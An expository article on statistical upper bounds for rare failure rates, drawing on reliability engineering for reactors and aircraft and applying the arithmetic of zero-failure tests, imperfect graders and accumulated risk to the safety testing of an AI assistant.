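# Statistical bounds on failure rates and what they say about rare catastrophes

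## What a bound on a failure rate says

A statistical bound on a failure rate is an upper limit on how often a system fails, calculated from a sample of its behaviour. For example, an engineer might run a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software through several thousand simulated emergencies, see no failures, and conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than some small fraction of such emergencies. Reliability engineers have made such claims about aircraft, trains and telephone exchanges for decades, and researchers now apply the same statistics to machine-learning systems. The statistics work well for common, tolerable failures, but are harder to use when a failure is so rare that a test of reasonable length would probably miss it and so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

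Suppose a company tests an AI assistant before release by sending it 3,000 requests, and finds no serious violations, such as an answer with working instructions for a weapon. After release, the assistant will answer one million requests a day, so the test covers only as many requests as it will answer in a little over four minutes. The company wants to know what this result lets it claim about the first year, when the assistant will answer 365 million requests.

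### The parts of a rate guarantee

A rate guarantee is a statement that, with a given confidence, a system's failure rate or average loss is at most a given number. To make one, testers must specify the event they count, the unit of exposure they count it over, the upper bound they claim, the confidence level, and the source of the trials.

The bound covers only the chosen event. If the company's graders look only for weapon instructions, a test that finds no violations is little evidence about fraud. The bound also covers only the violations that the graders recognise. If they overlook half of all violations, the true rate is twice the rate they observe.

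Exposure is the amount of use over which the testers count failures: requests, hours, miles or reactor-years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that the right unit depends on what the system does. A system that continuously controls something dangerous needs a failure rate over time. A reactor's shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so it is better measured by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one randomly drawn use. For flight-control electronics, they suggest a rate per flight instead of per hour, because the danger peaks at take-off and landing. The assistant's violations can likewise be counted per request or per conversation. A rate of one in 10,000 requests is about one in 200 conversations if each conversation has 50 requests and violations occur independently.

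The bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, not a best guess. A system that fails once in a million uses may still have a ceiling of one in 1,000 because the testers did not run enough trials to support a lower one. When a test ends with no failures, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the ceiling from the number of trials. The confidence level is the share of repeated tests in which the procedure would give a ceiling at or above the true failure rate.

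### Where the trials come from

The standard calculation assumes that the trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every trial comes from the same source and none affects another, like repeated rolls of one die. If each of n such trials fails with probability p, the binomial probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. For zero failures, this is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on 1% of uses therefore completes 100 uses without a failure with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

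A system that runs all the time has no separate trials to count. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) recommends continuous-time models for such systems. The simplest is the Poisson model with a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Under this model, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). At one failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of 1,000 hours without a failure is again about 37%. The binomial and Poisson models agree closely when trials are many and failures are rare, so engineers switch readily between "per use" and "per hour" rates.

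Salako and Zhao treat the assumption that real trials are i.i.d. as a postulate, which nobody can know for certain to be true. They find it reasonable when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to the same state between demands. It is less reasonable when one input leads to the next, because a run of similar inputs can pass through the same faulty region of a program and cause a cluster of failures.

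Some methods need only exchangeability, which is weaker than independence. Trials are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Suppose the company's testers draw 3,000 requests at random from a stored log of one million, without repeats. These draws are not strictly independent, since each one slightly changes what remains in the log, but they are exchangeable because every ordering of them is equally likely. That is enough to treat the next draw from the log as one more of the same kind, but it gives no assurance about a request from anywhere else.

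Trials support a claim about the distribution they are drawn from, so a claim about real use needs trials drawn from the operational profile, the distribution of situations a system meets in real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that reliability is a property of a product working in a particular environment. They noted that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If the assistant's testers wrote their 3,000 requests themselves, the result holds for the sort of requests testers write, which may differ from those users send.

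### Confidence and probability

Suppose the trials are sound and the testers report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. Most people misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below p. The mistake is common even among people who use statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

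The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, defines a 95% confidence procedure as one that, over repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Any single bound the testers compute is either true or false. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds the often omitted condition that the long-run 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. A failure rate above the bound fits the data poorly under those assumptions but remains possible.

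Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show the difference between a confidence level and the probability that a particular interval is right. The procedure estimates an average from two observations. If the first is larger, it reports an interval containing every number, and otherwise it reports an empty interval. Over many samples it captures the true average half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it contains the average. Neyman denied that his theory of confidence intervals gave the probability that a particular interval is right. He offered it as a rule of behaviour that keeps the long-run share of errors low. When he first presented it in 1934, a critic, Bowley, wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", because it did not supply the probability people wanted.

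Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products, and a product passes only if it never fails during the test. The test is long enough that a product just worse than the required failure rate passes 5% of the time. If 990 of the products are just worse than required and 10 are nearly perfect, about 50 of the bad ones pass along with the 10 good ones, so roughly five in six of the products that pass do not meet the requirement. The 95% confidence level is still correct, because only about 50 of the 1,000 tests produced a false bound. If instead 900 products are nearly perfect and 100 are just worse than required, about 905 pass, and more than 99% of those meet the requirement. A product that passes gets the same certificate in both cases, but its chance of meeting the requirement depends on how many of the tested products were good.

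A Bayesian analysis includes that information explicitly. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and uses Bayes's theorem to update it on the results. The resulting posterior distribution does give a probability that the rate is below p. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a "frequency" as the outcome of repeated trials and a "probability" as a degree of belief. In these terms, a failure rate is a frequency, and the posterior is a probability about that frequency. A confidence level is also a frequency, namely how often the procedure would give a true bound.

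Calculating a posterior requires a prior, which somebody has to defend. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident, before any testing, that software fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet a strict industrial safety standard. Few assessors could honestly specify a full probability distribution over failure rates. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of belief, like the assessor's, and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

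Littlewood and Strigini found that classical and Bayesian answers generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor has very strong prior beliefs. For the rarest failures, though, much of the argument has to rest on prior beliefs because testing can supply so little evidence.

### Failure rate, expected harm and the chance of a catastrophe

Even a bound that is certainly true may bound the wrong quantity. This is easy to miss because "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation of its severity, and people confuse the two. Regulators or the public often mean a third quantity, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a period of use.

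Two invented systems show how much the choice matters. System A fails once in 1,000 uses, and each failure does 1 unit of harm, such as a wrong refund. System B fails once in a million uses, and each failure does 10 million units. The expected, or average, harm per use is the failure rate multiplied by the harm per failure. In this example, a catastrophe is any single failure that does at least 500 units of harm, and each system runs for one million independent uses.

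| | System A | System B | System B, harm cut to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm per use | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe in a million uses | 0 | about 63% | about 63% |

B's failure rate is a thousand times lower than A's, but its expected harm is ten thousand times higher. The last column shows that expected harm and the chance of a catastrophe can also give different rankings. If engineers reduced the damage from B's failure to 500 units, its expected harm would fall to half of A's, but B would still be the only one that could produce a catastrophe. Unlike the two per-use figures, the chance of a catastrophe also depends on the number of uses. Over 1,000 uses instead of a million, B's would be about 0.1%.

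A test that only counts failures measures the first row. In a test of 1,000 uses, A would have no failures about 37% of the time and B about 99.9% of the time, so B would look safer even though it can do more damage. To bound expected harm, testers must also know something about how bad the failures get, which is hardest to learn when a few extreme losses dominate the average.

Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as expected harm, or probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer "probability and consequence", and would have an analyst list what can go wrong, how likely each scenario is and what damage it would do, then draw a curve showing how likely losses are to exceed each level. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell similarly writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that expected value is useful to someone who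 cares about average losses, but is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives more weight to the extremes. She would keep those extremes in the calculation even when their probabilities look small, and wants any decision to ignore a rare but grave event to be explicit.

### How low the required rates are

In civil aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on the severity of the failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the limits for large aircraft in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They apply to failure conditions, such as the loss of a particular function, and are expressed as average rates per flight hour. The ceilings are as follows, each "on the order of" the figure given.

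| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

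The limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. British regulators derived it while certifying Concorde. They judged that system faults of all kinds should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours, assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowed rate by a hundred. The FAA cautions that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the limit is not sufficient by itself. Manufacturers rely mainly on analysis of the design to argue that they have met it.

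One failure per billion hours is one in about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini justify such a strict requirement with the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, which at that rate would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure. They cite equally strict requirements from the same period. A key computer system for US air traffic control could be out of service for no more than three seconds a year, and a safety processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

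The company with the AI assistant has no comparable limit to meet. If it adopted aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours, but counted requests instead of hours, it would be claiming at most one serious violation in about 1,000 days of service, based on 3,000 requests.

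## Tests that end with no failures

If each request to the AI assistant independently has probability p of producing a violation, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 requests is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is practically zero if p is one in 100, about 5% if p is one in 1,000, and about 74% if p is one in 10,000. A test with no violations is therefore strong evidence against the highest of these rates and almost no evidence against the lowest.

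### The zero-failure bound

To turn a clean run into a bound, testers choose α, the largest chance of a false bound that they will accept. The confidence level is 1 − α. They then find the failure rate at which n clean trials in a row would have a probability of exactly α:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher than this p, a clean run would have had a probability below α.

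Taking logarithms simplifies the bound. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is approximately ln(1/α)/n. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/n. The company's 3,000 requests without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about one violation in 1,000 requests.

Medical researchers have used the rule of three since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its rate is below one in 500 with 95% confidence. Regulators want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale. The review warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is,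 because it treats an upper bound as an estimate.

The approximation is poor for very short tests, so the exact formula is better there. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled three answers from each model to each prompt, as a standard safety benchmark would. In 81.7% of the prompt and model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. For each of those pairs, the exact 95% ceiling on the failure rate is 63%. So a model could fail on a prompt more than half the time and still have a reasonable chance of giving three answers without a failure.

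The exact formula gives the number of clean trials that testers need to support a given ceiling.

| Ceiling on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 2.996 billion | about 4.605 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but each tenfold reduction in the upper bound on the failure rate takes ten times as many.

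Public AI safety benchmarks are too small to establish even the failure rate in the first row of the table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. If a model passes all 2,100, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in 701. For AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, the bound is one in 174. A model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

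### Why a better analysis does not reduce the number of trials

No method that uses only pass/fail results can certify a failure rate below p after fewer clean trials than the table requires. A system with a failure rate of exactly p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, and any method that certifies a system after n clean trials would then wrongly certify this one. To keep that probability at or below α, n must be at least ln(α)/ln(1 − p), or about ln(1/α)/p.

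Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a model's harm rate is one in 100 or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the choice is between one in 1,000 and half that, the same run cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. In the second case, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 9,204 clean trials before releasing the model. If both rates were ten times lower, the regulator would need 92,097.

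Kaur suggests getting more information from each trial by using a stricter scoring rule, which also counts borderline answers as failures. Failures are then more common, so their absence is more informative. However, 3,000 clean trials under the stricter rule still give a ceiling of only one in 1,000 for the rate of the worst answers. To claim a lower ceiling, testers need reason to believe that borderline answers are much more common than the worst ones. If they knew that there were at least 100 borderline answers for every set of weapon instructions, the ceiling on weapon instructions would be one in 100,000. They would need evidence for that ratio from a source other than a clean test.

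### What happens after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design required a probability of failure on demand of no more than one in 1,000. Separately from the licensing process, the utility company offered to demonstrate this statistically. It planned to run 5,000 realistic emergencies, generated by a simulator, without a failure. For 99% confidence that the software met the requirement, 4,603 would have been enough.

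Had the plan allowed for one failure, the test would have needed 6,636 demands. A bad system can pass such a test either by never failing or by failing exactly once, so the testers must keep the sum of the two probabilities at or below α:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ α.

A test that allows two failures needs 8,403 demands, and one that allows nine needs 18,779. Good systems are more likely to pass the longer tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands, a tenth of the permitted rate, has only a 63% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test, but an 86% chance of passing the 6,636-demand test, which allows one failure.

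Testers have to choose the plan before they see any results. Suppose they plan for 4,603 demands without a failure, see one failure, and then decide to continue to a total of 6,636. A system with exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has a 1% chance of passing at the first stage. It also has a 0.6% chance of failing once in the first stage and never in the extension. The total chance of wrongly passing it is 1.6%, so the testers can no longer claim 99% confidence. If they keep extending the test after further failures, that chance grows.

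Repeating the test has a similar effect. As Littlewood and Wright point out, a system that takes the 4,603-demand test repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, it has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing many versions of a model and releasing one that happens to pass. If 20 versions are all just worse than required, and each takes a separate test at 95% confidence, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes.

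In practice, engineers would repair a known fault in a reactor's protection system, and the repaired software would no longer be the software they had tested. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The regulator in the reactor case would therefore count only failure-free demands since the last repair. Retraining a language model after a failure raises the same concern, since the training may also change the model's answers to unrelated requests.

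Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the count after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores the evidence that an early failure gives of a poor system. They calculate how many further failure-free demands an assessor should require, assuming that every failure probability seemed equally likely before the test. The number is 4,602 at the outset, 5,635 after a failure on the 1,000th demand, and 6,634 after a failure on the first.

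A late failure has the opposite effect. If the system fails on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more demands are required, because the long clean run before the failure still counts as evidence. This is risky if the repair might have made the system worse, since the calculation is valid only if the failure rate stays the same. A cautious regulator could require the larger of the original and recalculated numbers.

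### Graders that miss failures

A result of zero failures also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether each trial was a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a report that there was none.

Suppose the grader misses a share m of all failures. A trial then produces a recorded failure with probability p(1 − m), and the equation for a clean run becomes

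(1 − p(1 − m))^n = α.

The 95% ceiling is therefore about 3/(n(1 − m)). If the company's grader misses half of all violations, 3,000 clean requests give a ceiling of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If it misses 90%, the ceiling is one in 100.

Veterinary authorities face the same problem when they try to show that a country is free from a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that proof would require a perfect test of every animal. Authorities instead choose a low level of infection and calculate how likely a sample would be to have no positive results if the disease were present at that level. The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* includes the test's sensitivity, the share of infected animals it detects. This is the same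 quantity as 1 − m.

Testers usually have to estimate m. If they show the grader 20 known violations and it catches all of them, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it misses less than about 14% of violations. Allowing for a miss rate that high would raise the company's ceiling from one in 1,000 to about one in 860. The guaranteed confidence would fall to 90%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

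This works only if the known violations resemble the ones that might occur in the test. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an automated tool that searches for security flaws. The tool might trigger an attack that gives an intruder extra privileges but be unable to detect it. If the grader never detects a kind of failure, m is 1 for that kind, and no number of clean trials gives a bound on its rate.

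Graders also raise false alarms, which matters particularly when the grader is a language model, often called a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw share of answers a judge marks as correct is generally a biased estimate of the true share. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries while pursuing a goal. Its judge flags too many violations, and the paper reports both the raw rate and a rate corrected using the judge's measured error rates.

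In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of correction to certification. If a judge flags a share T of real failures and a share F of acceptable answers, it will flag a share F + (T − F)p of the answers from a system with failure rate p. They estimate T and F from a small set of human-labelled answers, then tighten the pass mark to allow for errors in the estimates. They prove that, if the judge is good enough, a safe system is more likely to pass this way than with the human labels alone.

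Feng and colleagues mainly illustrate their method with a permitted failure rate of 25%, and it is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. It would flag 1.089% of answers from a system exactly at the limit and 1% from a perfect system. To tell the two apart, the testers must know the false-alarm rate very precisely. By Feng and colleagues' formula, they would need about 34,000 acceptable answers labelled by people to give even a perfect system a 50% chance of passing at 95% confidence. Without the judge, people could certify the system at the same confidence by reading 2,995 answers and finding no failures.

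A better use of such a judge is to have people check every answer it flags. A test of 3,000 requests would produce about 30 false alarms, and after these checks the testers would need to correct only for failures the judge missed. Veterinary authorities similarly follow up each positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out.

### Testing for extremely rare failures

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long testers would need to verify the strictest requirements. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. They calculated the expected wait for the first failure when several copies run at once.

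| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant systems are expensive. A single failure would also be weak evidence. Testers would need to wait for three failures to limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse to 1%. With 10,000 copies, that would take an average of 342 years. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take the same time, since the rule of three requires three times the average interval between failures.

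To save time, developers might fix faults as they find them and project the improvement forward with a statistical model called a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

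To meet the one-in-a-billion requirement while processing ten inputs a second, the program could fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. According to the trend, it would reach that rate after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug that had to be fixed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a trend fitted to a few early bugs continues across many orders of magnitude, and nobody could check that assumption.

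Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown at much lower levels of reliability. They analysed failures from tests of a military-style command and control system, using a growth model to estimate the average time to the next failure as testing went on.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure | Test time divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
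| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them makes less difference. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

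They also asked what an observer should expect after a program has run for t0 hours without failing. Suppose the observer has no prior knowledge and treats every failure rate λ as equally likely beforehand. After the clean run, Bayes's theorem gives λ the probability density t0 × e^(−λt0). The chance of surviving a further t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over all possible rates gives

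probability of no failure in the next t hours = t0/(t0 + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. The paper acknowledges that assuming complete ignorance is unrealistic, but argues that other ways of representing ignorance would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what such systems require.

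### When long tests are practical

Some systems receive few inputs, and testers can run those inputs much faster than they would arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement if each test takes a tenth of a second. It is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 31.7 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month. A system that receives fewer inputs during a mission can have a higher failure rate per input and still meet the requirement, so it needs fewer tests.

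They considered these figures optimistic because a slow system often takes longer to process each input, and testers also need time to check whether its answer is right. Flight-control software, which processes at least ten inputs a second, does not benefit.

Testing is also practical when the target is modest. The reactor software needed only 4,603 clean demands because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that UK nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 clean demands.

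AI models are in some ways easier to test than flight computers. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and it can send a chatbot test requests much faster than users would. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on the size of a benchmark, but a large company could run many more. The company in the example answers a million requests a day, so with the same computing capacity it could run the three million trials needed for a one-in-a-million ceiling in three days. If each trial cost one cent, the test would cost $30,000.

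A one-in-a-billion ceiling would require three billion trials and cost $30 million. The trials would take about eight years at a million requests a day, or a month with 100 times the capacity. A rich company could afford that, so the test isn't impossible in the way Butler and Finelli's was. Checking the results could be harder. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of answers, people would have to read 30,000 false alarms in the smaller test and 30 million in the larger one.

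The cost also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial is a task that might take an AI agent hours and cost $10, even the three million trials would cost $30 million. Kaur warns against counting every message from a human attacker as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. Likewise, three million variations on a few hundred prompts can provide much less evidence than three million independent requests.

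Nearly 20 years after their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They argued that as tests get longer, other doubts become more important, such as whether the testing equipment and the grader are trustworthy. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the equipment cannot register a certain failure, more clean trials will not reduce that doubt, because broken equipment would produce the same clean record.

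## From a low rate to the chance of a single catastrophe

The 3,000 clean requests gave the company a ceiling of one violation in 1,000 requests. At that rate, an assistant answering a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 violations a day and 365,000 in its first year. The test result is also compatible with far fewer violations, or none. The company could budget for 1,000 wrong refunds a day, but if each violation is a set of working instructions for a weapon, it needs to know the chance that there will be even one.

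### How risk adds up over many uses

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting through N uses without a failure is (1 − p)^N. So

chance of at least one failure in N uses = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When Np is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to Np, so doubling the use roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches 63% when Np is 1 and 95% when Np is 3. An assistant at the one-in-1,000 ceiling would therefore very probably produce a violation within minutes of launch. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed Np, even if many copies share a fault and fail together.

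Suppose the company wants the chance of any violation in N uses to stay below ε. The failure rate must then be below 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N), which is about ε/N when ε is small. Setting this equal to 3/n, the 95% ceiling from the rule of three, gives

n ≈ 3N/ε.

To show that the chance of a violation in a billion uses is below 1%, the company would need about 300 billion tests without a violation. The exact formula gives the number of tests for other targets.

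| Highest acceptable chance of any failure | Clean tests per future use, at 95% confidence | Clean tests for a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 billion |
| 10% | 28 | 28 billion |
| 1% | 298 | 298 billion |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | about 3 trillion |

For the 365 million requests of the first year, a 1% target requires 109 billion clean tests, or about 300 for every request. They would cost about $1.1 billion at one cent each and take almost 300 years at a million a day. The 3,000 tests the company ran support a 1% claim about only the next ten requests, which arrive in less than a second. A Bayesian who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs less testing, but the t0/(t0 + t) formula still requires 99 clean uses for every future use.

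### One in a billion, over a whole fleet

Littlewood and Strigini used the same arithmetic to give a 10% chance of a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft flies about 3,500 hours a year, the fleet flies 105 million hours in total. At one failure per billion hours, Np is 0.105. At the same rate, a passenger on a ten-hour flight faces a risk of one in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini thought it reasonable to require this rate because the system would be one of many on the aircraft, each with its own chance of failing.

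Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, starts instead from the regulator's wording, which requires a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Rushby takes a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. The allowance is then one failure in ten million hours, and dividing it among 100 failure conditions, as the British regulators did for Concorde, again gives each a limit of about one in a billion hours.

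If all 100 conditions were exactly at that limit, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of this fleet would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet flies ten times as much, so its expected number would be ten. These figures are not forecasts, because most conditions on a real aircraft should be much rarer than the limit. But an hourly limit that suits one fleet can be far too lax for a larger one, and successful products tend to be used more than their designers planned for. By 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

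### When the first failure is the last

A ceiling on the failure rate cannot rule out a catastrophe unless it is zero. If each use has a fixed chance p of failure, the chance of no failure in N uses is (1 − p)^N. For any p above zero, this shrinks towards zero as N grows, so with enough use a failure becomes almost certain. A lower rate only delays it, with the chance of at least one failure passing 50% after about 0.69/p uses. For the assistant, that is 17 hours if the rate is one in a million, and nearly two years if it is one in a billion.

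The chance of ever failing stays small only if the exposure ends or the failure rate keeps falling. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in the first year and halves each year after, the total chance over all future years is about 2%. If it stays at 1% a year, the total chance exceeds 50% after 69 years.

A rate is also an average over many repetitions, so it helps only someone who will live through many of them. A shop can treat wrong refunds as a running cost because profits on ordinary days cover them. Suppose a firm's capital grows by 5% in every year without a disaster, and each year brings a 1% chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out the firm. Its expected capital grows by almost 4% a year and reaches 48 times the original sum after 100 years, but by then the firm has a 63% chance of having nothing. The average is high only because the other 37% of outcomes are worth 131 times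 the original sum. An investor with small stakes in thousands of such firms would receive roughly the average, but a single firm would not.

An irreversible failure also leaves no chance to learn from it. Butler and Finelli's testers could wait for three failures before judging a system, and Littlewood and Wright could calculate how much more testing is needed after a failure. Neither method helps if the first failure is the catastrophe.

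Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that some decision-makers care about how many failures there will be, and others about whether there will be any. A company that pays compensation after each accident cares about the number. A public authority that will permit a system only if it is confident of no harm cares about whether there will be any, as does a manufacturer who fears that one early accident would turn the public against a new model. For the authority and the manufacturer, they argue, the failure rate is only a step in calculating what matters, the probability of getting through a given period without a mishap.

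### How far ahead a clean record reaches

A ceiling on the failure rate does not account for the possibility that a system has no relevant fault at all. Software does not wear out, so a program without such a fault will never fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) build on this in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If an assessor gives a probability P that the system is fault-free, its chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least P. To be 90% sure that a system will handle 10,000 demands without an accident, an assessor could show either that it fails on no more than about one demand in 100,000 or that it has a 90% probability of being fault-free.

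Few regulators would accept P on its own. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of flight software that is probably fault-free but, in the remaining 10% of cases, fails on 1% of flights. The regulator would want evidence that the failure rate is low even if there is a fault, and a clean operating record can supply some. Let q be the failure probability of a faulty system. After a clean record, Bayes's theorem gives the chance of surviving a further period as

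[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past],

where "past" and "future" are numbers of uses.

The assessor does not know q, and would struggle to defend any particular distribution of the remaining 1 − P of belief over its possible values. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every distribution compatible with P and reports the lowest answer that any of them gives. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst distribution puts all the remaining belief on a single intermediate value of q, where the fault causes failures rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to appear soon. If q were close to 1, a few uses without failure would show that there was no fault, and if it were close to 0, the fault would hardly matter.

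Suppose P is 90%, and the assessor wants to look five times as far ahead as the record covers, say 5,000 trips after 1,000 clean ones. The worst fault then causes a failure about once in 2,700 trips. A system with this fault would have a 69% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips cleanly, so the clean record reduces the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 7%. If the fault exists, it has an 84% chance of causing a failure in the next 5,000 trips. Multiplying 7% by 84% gives a 6% chance of failure, and so a 94% chance of completing those trips without a failure. This is Bishop and colleagues' main example.

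The formula gives these guaranteed chances for other starting beliefs:

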